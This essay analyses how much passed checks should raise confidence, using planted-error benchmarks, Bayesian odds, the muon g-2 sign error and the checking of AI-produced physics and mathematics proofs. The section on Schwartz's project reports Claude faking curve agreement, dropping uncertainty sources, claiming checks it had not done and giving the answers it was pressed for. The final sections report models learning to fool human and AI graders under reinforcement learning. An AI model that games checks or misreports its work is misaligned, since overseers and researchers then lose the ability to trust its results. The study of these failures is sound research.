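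### What planted errors measure badly

The detection rate for planted errors depends heavily on who plants them, because a tester could probably get a rate of 30% or 90% by choosing harder or easier errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found practically all of the errors in the first set, so the tester made a harder set, partly by deleting important text. On the harder set, the best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark, leaves out planted errors that an AI model finds easily.

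Detection rates also depend on what counts as finding an error. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught only 27% of the errors planted in the findings, results or conclusions of 115 papers. An error counted as caught only if the final review listed it as a weakness, so the 27% excludes some errors that the system noted in its working log but did not report.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) warns that contradictions written by a machine can read unnaturally. Someone who plants an error also usually changes only a sentence or an equation, so the rest of the paper often contradicts the change. An author's own conceptual mistake creates no such contradiction, because the author wrote the whole paper around it. Einstein's notebook, for example, was consistent with his mistaken belief that space stays flat in a static field, and nobody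 could have planted that error in 1912 because nobody knew it was an error.

Collections of real errors such as SPOT avoid artificial wording, but they contain only errors that someone has already noticed, and unnoticed errors may well be harder to find.

A method ecologists use to count fish can also estimate how many errors remain in a paper. Suppose one checker finds 12 errors and another finds 10, and 6 errors appear on both lists. The second checker found half of the first one's errors. If the two work independently, she probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 are left.

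The estimate is too low if both checkers tend to miss the same errors, and it leaves out any kind of error that neither ever finds. In the psychology papers, the AI systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. The tester knew about those seven only because the missing text had been in the original papers.

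## How much confidence should a passed check give?

How likely a claim is to be right after passing a check depends on how likely it was to be right beforehand, how often the check passes right claims, and how often it catches wrong ones. So if a check catches 60% of wrong claims, a claim that passes isn't necessarily 60% likely to be right.

Suppose a referee sees 1,000 claims over her career, of which 300 are right. Her check passes 98% of the right claims (she occasionally misapplies it) and 40% of the wrong ones. So 294 right claims and 280 wrong ones pass. A pass therefore raises her confidence that a claim is right from 30% to only 51% (294 out of 574).

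### The rule in odds form

The calculation is easier with *odds*, the number of right claims divided by the number of wrong ones. The odds were 300/700 before the check and 294/280 after it. The check multiplied the top number by 0.98 and the bottom one by 0.40, so it multiplied the odds by 0.98/0.40 = 2.45. In general,

odds after a pass = prior odds × P(pass if right)/P(pass if wrong),

where P stands for probability and the *prior* odds are the odds before the check. This is a form of Bayes' theorem, and statisticians call the fraction the *likelihood ratio*. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds. Here that gives 1.05/2.05, or 51%.

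If the claim passes three such checks, the referee multiplies by 2.45 three times. The odds become 0.43 × 2.45³ ≈ 6.3, which is a probability of 86%. Of the original 1,000 claims, 282 right ones and 45 wrong ones pass all three.

This works only if the checks are independent, meaning that a wrong claim that passed the first is no more likely than any other wrong claim to pass the second. If the later checks miss every error that the first missed, the same 280 wrong claims pass every time, and her confidence stays at 51%.

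Most real checks partly overlap. Suppose that 210 of the 700 wrong claims contain an error that none of her checks can detect, and that each check independently passes one in seven of the other 490. Each check still passes 280 wrong claims, a detection rate of 60%. But about 211 wrong claims pass all three checks, so her confidence reaches only 57%. More checks of this kind could never raise it above 300/510, or 59%. Measuring each check's detection rate separately would not reveal the overlap.

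The prior matters just as much. For a claimed solution to a famous unsolved problem, a prior of 1% may be too high. Starting from 1%, one passed check raises the probability that the proof is right to 2.4%, and three independent passes raise it to 13%. It would take six to make the proof more likely right than wrong. These numbers make Scott Aaronson's offer of $200,000, made before he had studied Deolalikar's proof in detail, look less reckless.

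### Three groups with the same wrong sign

Agreement between checkers can be misleading, as physicists learned when they calculated the magnetism of the muon. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and acts as a tiny magnet whose strength depends on a number called g. The simplest quantum theory gives g = 2, but particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon make it slightly larger. An undiscovered particle would change g too, so physicists calculate (g − 2)/2 from the Standard Model and compare it with experiment. In 2001 an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured this quantity as (116,592,020 ± 160) × 10⁻¹¹. The result differed from the prediction by 2.6 standard deviations, which some physicists saw as a hint of supersymmetry.

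A small part of the prediction comes from *light-by-light scattering*, in which photons near the muon scatter off each other through particles that contain quarks. Most of this part comes from the neutral pion. In 1995, Toichiro Kinoshita's group and a group around Johan Bijnens both calculated that the pion lowers the prediction by almost 60 units. They had the size about right, but the pion raises the prediction. *Scalar and pseudoscalar meson pole terms in the hadronic light-by-light contributions*, by Bartoš, Dubničková and colleagues, also had a minus sign in 2001, but the revised version has a plus sign.

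If each group had a 90% chance of getting the sign right and their errors were independent, all three would agree on the right sign 72.9% of the time and on the wrong sign 0.1% of the time. Anyone who began with no opinion about the sign and trusted this reasoning would have been 99.9% sure of the wrong answer after seeing the three groups agree. The physicists involved regarded the results as independent. In *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution*, Hayakawa and Kinoshita call the other two groups' results independent.

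Their own error came from FORM, an algebra program. The calculation uses a symbol, ε, which equals +1 or −1 for each of the 24 possible orders of the four directions of space and time. Squaring ε and adding up the results, with the sign that relativity assigns to each direction, should give −24. FORM gives +24 because its convention gives ε an extra factor of i, the square root of −1. According to Physics Today's *Correcting a Correction Weakens a Whiff of Supersymmetry* (2002), ignoring this convention did no harm in Kinoshita's earlier calculations with FORM. The program's good record was therefore no evidence that he was using it correctly here.

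Kinoshita's 1985 calculation had a plus sign, which was correct only because the same mistake with ε and a second sign error cancelled. When his group corrected the second error in 1995, the sign became wrong. In *Pion pole contribution to hadronic light-by-light scattering and muon anomalous magnetic moment*, Blokland, Czarnecki and Melnikov call the 1985 calculation correct, but Hayakawa and Kinoshita's more detailed account shows that only its sign was correct.

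Bijnens's group made a different mistake. *Comment on the Pion Pole Part of the Light-by-Light Contribution* explains that the group had calculated the term twice, independently, and had the correct sign on paper both times. They then gave both versions the same wrong sign when they entered the overall factor into the program that did the final integration. Because the two versions agreed with each other and with earlier results, the group "saw no reason to doubt" the answer.

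Two groups that make unrelated mistakes usually get different wrong answers. Ellingsrud and Strømme's bug, for example, gave a different number from the physicists' count of cubics. But a sign has only two possible values, so any two groups that get it wrong will agree. The match in size was therefore good evidence for the size but much weaker evidence for the sign.

The published minus sign probably also affected how hard people looked for errors, since a group that got a minus sign could stop looking. Otherwise unrelated errors can survive this way because they agree with an earlier result.

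Critics warned that a negative pion term didn't fit what the theory of quarks predicts at very short distances. Bijnens and colleagues had tested this and found that the numbers matched once they included another contribution that their method required. They took the match as reassurance, but the result that passed the check was wrong.

### What exposed the error

Knecht and Nyffeler (2001), in *Hadronic light-by-light corrections to the muon g-2*, recalculated the pion term partly because both earlier groups had at some stage changed its sign for reasons that were hard to follow. The earlier work relied on heavy numerical integration, which makes it hard to see where a sign comes from. Knecht and Nyffeler did more of the integration by hand and reduced the rest to two variables. The main part of the remaining integrand was a product of functions that are positive everywhere, so its integral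 had to be positive. Using the same model of the pion as others had, they got a result of exactly the same size as before but with the opposite sign.

They then tested the sign with a limiting case. If you treat the pion as a point, the term grows without limit as C(ln Λ)², where Λ is the highest energy included in the calculation and C is a constant. Their formula gave C ≈ 0.025. Knecht, Nyffeler and colleagues, in *Hadronic Light-By-Light Scattering Contribution to the Muon g-2*, calculated C by a largely different method, which requires only knowing how certain quantities change with energy, and got +0.0248.

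### What makes a check strong

That limiting case was a strong check because a sign error in the formula would have made C negative. Bijnens's group had varied their model of the pion and found no major problem with the size of the term, but no number of such variations would have revealed a wrong sign. Confidence in a passed check should therefore depend on how often the check would catch the mistakes this author is likely to have made, which may be quite different from its average detection rate.

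Blokland and colleagues chose their checks in this way. They also used FORM, but allowed for its convention for ε. They tested their code on a related effect of the pion, which has to be positive because it depends on the rate of a process in particle collisions, and a rate can't be negative. They got +3.7 units, whereas a mistake with ε would have given a negative number.

Using a different route to the answer also helps, because an error in one calculation is then less likely to occur in the other. Having different people do the calculations is not enough. The two calculations in Bijnens's group were independent until they came together at the last step, which is where they went wrong.

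The check should also come after the author has settled on the claim. Suppose an author tests a formula against a limiting case and rewrites it until it passes. The formula will then pass when a referee tries the same limiting case, whether it is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The author's testing may well have improved the formula. The referee can allow for that with a higher prior, but she shouldn't count the same check again.

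Checkers can fool themselves in a similar way by choosing which results to mention. If a wrong claim is put through ten independent checks, each with a 40% chance of passing it, it will pass four on average. Someone who reported only those four would multiply the odds that the claim is right by 2.45⁴, or 36, even though the six failures should have all but ruled it out.

### When a claim fails

The same rule applies to a failed check. In the referee's case, 2% of right claims and 60% of wrong ones fail, so a failure divides the odds that a claim is right by 30. A claim's probability of being right falls from 30% to 1.4%. But a claim that was 99% likely to be right beforehand is still 77% likely to be right, and the most likely explanation for the failure is that the check is faulty, as when Einstein wrongly expected space to be flat.

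Hayakawa and Kinoshita faced this choice when Knecht and Nyffeler's result contradicted theirs. Either group could have been wrong, and they narrowed it down step by step:

1. They repeated their own calculation and got −55.6 units again. This ruled out a careless slip but not a mistake in the method.
2. They put Knecht and Nyffeler's formula into their own integration program and got +55.6. Both groups had therefore integrated correctly, and the disagreement had to come from an earlier step.
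3. They tried to derive that formula with FORM and got the opposite sign, even when they used Knecht and Nyffeler's own way of extracting the magnetic moment.
4. They noticed that Knecht and Nyffeler had used a different program, REDUCE, and tested both programs on the sum that should equal −24. REDUCE gave the right answer and FORM gave +24.
5. They replaced the products of ε with an explicit formula, and their own result became +55.6.

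The fourth step took very little work and settled the matter, because they already knew what the answer had to be.

The gap between the Brookhaven measurement and the Standard Model was also a failed check. It could have meant a new particle, a faulty measurement or a mistake in the prediction. Knecht and Nyffeler had urged physicists to re-examine the prediction before drawing conclusions about new physics. Miller (2002) reported for the experimental team in *The Muon Anomaly* that correcting the sign reduced the gap to about 1.6 standard deviations.

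Physics World's *Uncertainty over muon result* put the chance that the remaining difference was a fluke at 13%. This is a common misreading of a p-value, which is calculated by assuming that the theory and the experiment are both right. The chance of a fluke also depends on how often such a difference would occur if one of them were wrong, and on how likely such an error was beforehand.

The gap between prediction and experiment has since reappeared and closed again. *Status of the hadronic light-by-light contribution to the muon g-2* (Rebhan, Cappiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that an international group's 2020 prediction disagreed with experiment, but the group's 2025 prediction agrees within the uncertainties. The group's main change was to take a larger term from computer simulations, because new collision data contradicted the data it had used before. Until physicists resolve that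 contradiction, they can't be sure that the 2020 disagreement was a false alarm.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The main objection to this arithmetic is that the numbers are usually guesses. A referee can't look up what share of similar claims were right, and that share depends on whether the comparison is with papers on the same subject, papers by the same author or attempts at the same problem. The share of wrong claims that pass is even harder to estimate, because it depends partly on errors nobody has thought of. Trials with planted errors provide some measured rates, but those rates apply to other papers and other errors.

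She can still try a range of values. The table gives the chance that a claim that passes one check is correct, assuming 98% of correct claims pass.

| Prior | 70% of wrong claims pass | 40% pass | 10% pass | 1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 13% | 21% | 52% | 92% |
| 30% | 38% | 51% | 81% | 98% |
| 50% | 58% | 71% | 91% | 99% |

If she can only place the prior between 10% and 50%, and the share of wrong claims that pass between 10% and 70%, her confidence in a claim that passes could be anywhere from 13% to 91%. That range is too wide to be much use as a verdict, and quoting a single figure from the middle would be misleading.

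Some conclusions don't need precise numbers, though. If a claimed proof for a famous problem has a prior of 1% or less, passing a check that catches 99% of wrong proofs raises its probability of being correct to about 50% at best. Two referees with very different priors can also agree on how much a check should change the odds, so it is more useful for them to report that likelihood ratio than their final opinions.

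The false alarm rate has little effect on how much confidence a pass should give. Varying the share of right claims that pass from 90% to 100% moves the 51% in the first example only between 49% and 52%. The rate matters much more when a well-supported claim fails. With a prior of 99%, a claim that fails is still 94% likely to be right if the check rejects 10% of right claims, but only 14% likely if it rejects 0.1%. So it is worth trying the check on several results that are certainly right before announcing that an established result is wrong.

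A guess about shared errors can also set an upper limit on confidence. If 5% of wrong claims contain an error that every available check would miss, passing any number of checks can multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 20. A claim that started with a 30% chance of being true can't get above 90%, and one that started at 1% can't get above 17%.

Published uncertainties often leave out shared errors. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Neutral Pseudoscalar Mesons, Hadron Light-by-Light Scattering, and the Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* that the pion and two related particles contribute +84.3 units, with an uncertainty of 0.8. Another method gives +91.2, a difference of more than eight times that uncertainty. Ye and colleagues conclude that physicists don't yet know this part of the prediction to better than 5%.

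Nobody now disputes the sign of the pion's contribution. Calculations based on data give a positive total for light-by-light scattering, about 103 units, and simulations that start from the theory of quarks give about 123. But physicists disagree about the sign of a smaller contribution, from particles called tensor mesons. The 2020 estimate was +0.9. A later analysis used the same simple model of these particles but avoided a mathematical problem in the earlier method, and got a negative result about three times as large. Rebhan and colleagues get about +11 from a different model, which would close most of the gap between the two totals. They point out that no experiment has yet measured the quantity that makes their result positive.

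## What have these checks caught and missed in research done by AI?

In 2026, AI systems began producing research that physicists and mathematicians had to judge with the checks they use on each other's work. One of the first results was a formula for gluons, the particles that carry the strong force between quarks.

### A formula that replaced zero

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) studies *scattering amplitudes*, which physicists use to calculate how likely one set of particles is to collide and produce another. Each gluon spins in one of two ways, labeled plus and minus. Physicists had often assumed that the amplitude is zero when only one gluon is minus, at least to a first approximation.

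The usual argument that the result is zero relies on counting vectors. The calculation for n gluons contains n vectors that describe how the gluons spin, and it multiplies each one by another such vector or by a momentum. With the right choice of reference direction, the product of any two of these vectors is zero. Each of the n vectors then needs its own momentum, but at most n − 2 are available, so every term is zero. Guevara and colleagues point out that this choice is impossible when the gluons line up in a particular way. This alignment can occur only if the gluons' momenta are complex numbers or if space and time have two dimensions each, so no experiment can test the result directly.

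Physicists can calculate the amplitudes with the *Berends–Giele recursion*, which builds up the answer for n gluons from the answers for fewer gluons and is equivalent to adding up every possible process. The expressions soon become unwieldy, with 32 terms for six gluons. But when one gluon comes in and all the others go out, they reduce to short products. For four gluons, the amplitude is

¼(s₁₂ + s₂₃)(s₃₄ + s₄₁),

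where each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons, and swapping the two labels reverses its sign. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a similar formula for any number of gluons, which always gives 1, −1 or 0. The guess extended a pattern from only four cases (three to six gluons), which is weak evidence. However, another OpenAI model then found a proof, and Guevara and colleagues checked the formula by hand against the recursion. They also report that it passes five other checks.

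| Check | What a correct formula has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Cyclicity | Starting the list of gluons at a different one, without changing their cyclic order, leaves the amplitude the same |
| Reflection | Reversing the order changes the sign if the number of gluons is odd, and changes nothing if it is even |
| U(1) decoupling | A photon-like particle doesn't interact with gluons, so if one gluon moves through every place in the order, the amplitudes add up to zero |
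| Kleiss–Kuijf identities | More general sums over different orders also cancel |
| Weinberg's soft theorem | As one gluon's energy approaches zero, the amplitude approaches the amplitude without that gluon, times a known factor |

The decoupling check is easy to try on four gluons. Suppose s₁₄ is +1 and s₁₂, s₁₃, s₂₃, s₂₄ and s₃₄ are −1, which is possible for some momenta. The formula gives 1 for the order 1234, −1 for 1342 and 0 for 1423, which add up to zero, as the check requires. If someone had written s₁₄ instead of s₄₁ in the formula, the three values would be 0, 0 and −1, and the check would have exposed the mistake.

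However, none of the five checks in the table could have distinguished the new formula from the old answer. They relate amplitudes only to other amplitudes, so they also hold if every amplitude is zero or twice its correct value. The recursion rules out both possibilities because it fixes the actual values.

The five checks are also not independent. The formula singles out gluon 1 as the incoming one. Guevara and colleagues used cyclicity to define the answer when a different gluon comes in, so the formula could not fail the cyclicity check. Reflection and decoupling are special cases of the Kleiss–Kuijf identities, so a formula that satisfies those identities passes both checks.

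Once a proof exists, these checks serve to catch mistakes in the recursion it starts from. The proof shows that nearly all the recursion's terms vanish when one gluon comes in. If the proof is right, trying the formula on more examples adds nothing. But Guevara and colleagues first had to adapt the recursion to the unusual alignment, and a mistake there would carry over into the formula even if the proof were right. The five checks can catch such a mistake because they follow from the definition of an amplitude. Guevara and colleagues say that the adapted recursion passes all five, but leave the details for a later paper.

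OpenAI announced that its model had spent about 12 hours on the problem and produced a "formal proof". In *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, a post on a forum for Lean users, Huschenbeth (2026) asked what this meant, since OpenAI hadn't said what language the proof was in. The published proof is written in ordinary words and equations, so the word "formal" is not enough to show that a computer has checked it.

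### A draft that looked finished after three days

Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, found many errors when he supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a calculation that he was confident he could do himself. The *C-parameter* describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. Its distribution has a kink, the Sudakov shoulder, where the standard approximations give nonsense, and Claude had to correct the prediction there. Schwartz gave it only written instructions, as he might a graduate student, and did not edit any files himself.

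After three days, Claude had written a 20-page draft in which the theoretical curves agreed with a computer simulation. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the curves match instead of looking for the errors behind the mismatch. Such agreement is normally good evidence for a theory, but these curves would have matched whether or not the theory was right.

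Claude later made a graph with an uncertainty band. It left out one of the three sources of uncertainty because the variations seemed too large, and it adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The graph in the finished paper, which Schwartz has checked and considers correct, looks similar to the faked one, so he could not have found the problem by looking at the graph alone.

The most serious error was in the *factorisation formula*, which splits the calculation into separate parts for the initial collision, the jets of particles and the low-energy radiation. Everything else in the paper depended on this formula. Claude had copied something from a different physical system without adapting it, and even Schwartz missed this at first because the formula looked natural. It took him hours to confirm that the part for the jets was wrong. Claude then corrected it after a single instruction.

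Asking Claude to check its own work did not expose these problems. At one point it reported no more errors while the factorisation formula was still wrong. It also claimed to have verified results it hadn't checked. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with simpler calculations, it wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. He also found that if he pressed Claude long enough, it would give the answer he seemed to want. Training on human approval may encourage this habit.

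Standard cross-checks worked much better, although Claude didn't know which ones to do. Schwartz had it test *renormalisation group invariance*. Each part of the factorised calculation depends on an energy scale physicists can choose freely, and these dependences have to cancel in the final prediction. He also had it test *fixed-order limits*, where expanding the formula in powers of the force's strength has to reproduce terms physicists already know.

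Each of the standard checks exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude took about five minutes per check, while Schwartz estimates that a student who didn't know how to do them might take two weeks. He doesn't report how many errors each check found or missed, so his account doesn't give a detection rate.

One limiting-case check was useless because Claude had built the expected answer into the code. It could not implement a complicated formula, so it used a simpler one that multiplied a known result by a correction factor. The simpler formula gives the known result when the factor is 1, even if it is wrong everywhere else. Schwartz found the problem after hours of debugging.

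He also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. The models caught some of each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had struggled with. But in a few cases all three missed the same terms. None of them could correctly apply *MS-bar subtraction*, a convention for removing infinite quantities together with certain constants, or work out what to do with a leftover log(4π). Like the sign error in the muon calculation, this problem involved a convention, which the models had probably learned from many of the same textbooks and papers. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed.

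Getting the results right took about a week, more than twice as long as the first draft took. Schwartz says his expertise was essential, and someone who could not have done the calculation might well have accepted the draft with the matching curves. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, and a single project can't show how common they are.

### Did OpenAI prove the right theorem about fluids?

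OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came with a Lean version, so people didn't have to rely on an AI system's claim to have verified it. The doubts were about whether the proof answered the right question and whether the Lean version matched the written one.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal system proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force can reach infinite speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. The system found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version. The written proof is 166 pages long, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*.

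In an early report, Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. That is reasonable for the theorem in the Lean code, but a mathematician still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses to judge whether it solves the prize problem. For example, if the definitions accidentally allowed the force itself to become infinite, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless, but Lean would still accept it. Reading the statement and definitions is far less work than reading 166 pages.

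The official description of the Navier-Stokes prize problem offers four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one is enough. OpenAI says it proved C and D, which allow an external force. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can reach infinite speed without such a force. Three mathematicians proved in September that OpenAI's method can't answer that question, because the infinite speed disappears when the force is removed. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the prize problem is settled but the most important problem is still open.

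Comparing the Lean theorem with the official text would not have revealed this, because the two agree. The official text allowed an answer that most experts find less interesting. Howlett writes that the model, in a sense, found and exploited a loophole. But OpenAI says it assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so the model did not itself choose the version with a force.

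OpenAI may also have misunderstood how the proof works. Early reports said the model had used a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. IT之家 reports that by mid-October, several experts who had read the proof thought it used a different method. The mathematician Gonzalo Cao-Labora suggested that OpenAI had rushed to publish before it understood the proof.

### When the paper and the code contain different proofs

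In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example of a Lean proof that doesn't match the written one. They gave ChatGPT a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked ChatGPT to write the same argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the code.

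Anyone who relied on the code to check the written proof would have wrongly concluded that the proof was correct. Setting x to zero reveals the mistake, because the original expression then equals 1 and the wrong product equals −1.

The mismatch they found in the Navier–Stokes proof is subtler. One step solves an equation for an unknown function, given another function F, and bounds the size of the solution's first m derivatives. The paper's bound uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the bound in the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5, so the Lean result is weaker and does not verify the paper's estimate.

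The estimate in the paper still seems to be right. The proof splits F into waves, each with a frequency k made up of two whole numbers:

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of each wave is at most a constant times 1/|k|^(m+4).
2. Solving the equation can multiply this by about |k|, according to an earlier result in the paper.
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|^m, which leaves 1/|k|³.
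4. The number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite.

The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets 1/|k|⁴ instead, which also has a finite sum, so this difference is probably harmless. A second mismatch is in an estimate involving pressure, where the Lean version depends on an additional quantity and uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the two estimates are hard to compare.

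They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they want it to go through ordinary peer review. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking. GPT-6 Astra identified the extra derivative in three minutes and 24 seconds when the team asked whether this particular step matched the Lean code. AI systems may be useful for comparing papers with code, though this example doesn't show how many mismatches they would miss without a hint about where to look.

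Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, so perfectly faithful translation into Lean is impossible in general. Their claim is about the hardest cases, and people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code, as the team did.

### How physicists checked the Yang–Mills proof

The committee of physicists that examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof also concentrated on whether the definitions and problem statements agreed with the standard ones, and whether the Lean version matched the written one, as Douglas and colleagues explain in their November 3 update. A week later they declared themselves satisfied. Two weeks would have been far too short to read roughly a million lines of code and understand the written proof, but they could rely on Lean to check the individual steps.

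OpenAI's model had produced the written proof by September 9, but the Lean version was not complete until October 16, according to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. That was more than five weeks later, compared with 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it delayed the release because the work was long and complex.

The proof also had a plausible starting point in techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, which makes it more likely to be correct than a completely new approach would be. Edward Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work, so a reader could easily have thought the proof more novel than it was.

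The committee kept the material private while it worked, and mathematicians advising OpenAI on how to publish its results called for immediate release. Douglas and colleagues cite the weakness of the first formal theorem as a reason for a short delay, but secrecy also prevented others from checking the work. Within hours of the committee releasing the Lean code, other groups began using AI agents to write their own explanations, as *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* describes.

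On November 25, the committee released everything else it had received from OpenAI, marking it as unassessed and listing the problems it knew about. The release included work on the theory of quarks and gluons, and on an SU(5) theory that OpenAI had described as a "unified completion of the Standard Model". *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same critical blog, objects that this theory has no Higgs field, which gives particles their masses in the Standard Model.

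A physicist can check this objection from the list of fields in the theory without reading the proof. If the post is right, the theory isn't a completion of the Standard Model, even if OpenAI's theorem about it is correct. The post also criticizes the work on quarks and gluons for not establishing the physics that researchers most want to derive, such as why quarks are confined. That criticism concerns the result's importance and gives no reason to doubt the proof. The post calls the committee's assessments of both theories highly incomplete.

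### Hundreds of papers at once

Five physicists examined the Yang–Mills proof, but most of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October have had no comparable review. Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that an ordinary paper takes eight to ten hours to referee. At that rate, one person would need roughly 6,000 to 7,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, to referee all 722. Mathematicians say it will take years just to digest the results, according to IT之家.

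The Next Web reported that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned the others could contain errors. The corrections and retractions so far don't show what share of the papers are wrong, because mathematicians have probably looked first at the results that most interest them, and perhaps nobody has read some of the others carefully.

The First Proof project tested AI systems on research mathematics, using questions whose answers were already known to make checking easier. Mathematicians took the questions from their own unpublished research and kept their proofs secret while people tried the questions on AI systems. They could then compare each AI answer with a known proof, and they already knew which steps were difficult. They still had to read the answers, since a correct proof can differ from the known one. For the 372 open problems in OpenAI's October release,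 mathematicians had no known proofs to compare the answers with.

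## Do the checks hold when the author is trained to pass them?

Researchers usually measure a check's detection rate on mistakes that nobody designed to pass it. But many AI systems learn by having a grader score their answers, so their mistakes may be of a different kind. To see how much this matters, suppose the referee's check from earlier, which passes 98% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, is used on an AI system that can solve 30% of the questions people give it.

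If the system answers each question once and its mistakes are honest, a passing answer has a 51% chance of being right, as before.

If the system can make up to five attempts to pass the check, more wrong answers get through. On a question it can't solve, each attempt has a 60% chance of failing, so all five fail with a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A wrong answer passes the other 92% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, about 300 right answers and 646 wrong ones pass, so a passing answer has only a 32% chance of being right. This assumes that each attempt contains a different mistake. If all five contained the same mistake, they would all get the same verdict, and the false pass rate would stay at 40%.

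A referee can correct for repeated attempts if she knows about them. An answer that passed the first time still has a 51% chance of being right. One that passed only on the fifth attempt is almost certainly wrong, because a system that could solve the question would hardly ever fail four times in a row. But she rarely sees the failed attempts, and an AI system can easily make many attempts.

Training on the check has a more lasting effect. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model that can't find the right answer may still learn which mistakes pass. Suppose right answers pass 98% of the time and wrong answers end up passing 95% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 0.98/0.95 ≈ 1.03, which raises a 30% probability to 31%.

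Training can also make more of the answers right. If the model now solved 60% of the questions, a passing answer would have a 61% chance of being right, even though the check added only one percentage point. The referee would need other evidence that the model had improved, because the pass rate rises whether the model learns to solve the questions or to fool the check.

### Wrong answers that people accept

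Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the grader is usually a second model that imitates people's judgments. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program. The training barely increased the share of correct answers, but people accepted many more of the wrong ones.

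| Task | Grader during training | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | A model of how people judge such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | A model of people's general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the story experiments. The grader never saw the story, and the model saw so little of it that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. A model in that position can learn only to sound right. When they reran the general-preference experiment with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gamed the grader. They did not repeat the human judgments. The missing text may not fully explain the gaming, because the newer model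 did not game the grader even when given shortened stories, although its accuracy then stayed near chance.

The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said they had withheld the stories from the grader on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either. Their paper hadn't explained this, and the experiment is poor evidence about training in which the grader has the information it needs. But a referee who can't follow a ninety-page derivation is in much the same position as a grader without the story.

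### Newer evidence from AI judges

More recent experiments avoid these problems by using school mathematics, where the judge sees the whole question and the researchers know the answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed near 20%. Wrong answers passed 65% of the time before training and 91% afterwards, while about 96% of right answers passed both times. By the odds rule, a passing answer was 28% likely to be right before training and 21% afterwards, barely more than the roughly 20% for an unchecked answer.

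Zhou had kept the model's accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning step by step. When it could reason, it got most problems right, and the gap between the pass rate and the accuracy was only about 9 percentage points. The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so this kind of gaming is most dangerous on problems the model usually gets wrong. Zhou found the same pattern without training when a model made several attempts and kept the one its judge preferred.

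*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested twelve pairings of a small model with an AI judge. The judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training and between 47% and 99% near the end of training. One judge went from 43% to 99%, so the rise from 40% to 95% in the example above is realistic for judges of this kind. The models' accuracy did not detectably improve in any pairing, and it fell sharply with the weakest judges. When Wang rewarded the larger model for right answers instead of the judge's approval, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so the problem was the judge, not the training method. The smaller model didn't clearly improve with either reward.

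In one answer that passed, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Casting out nines would have caught this.

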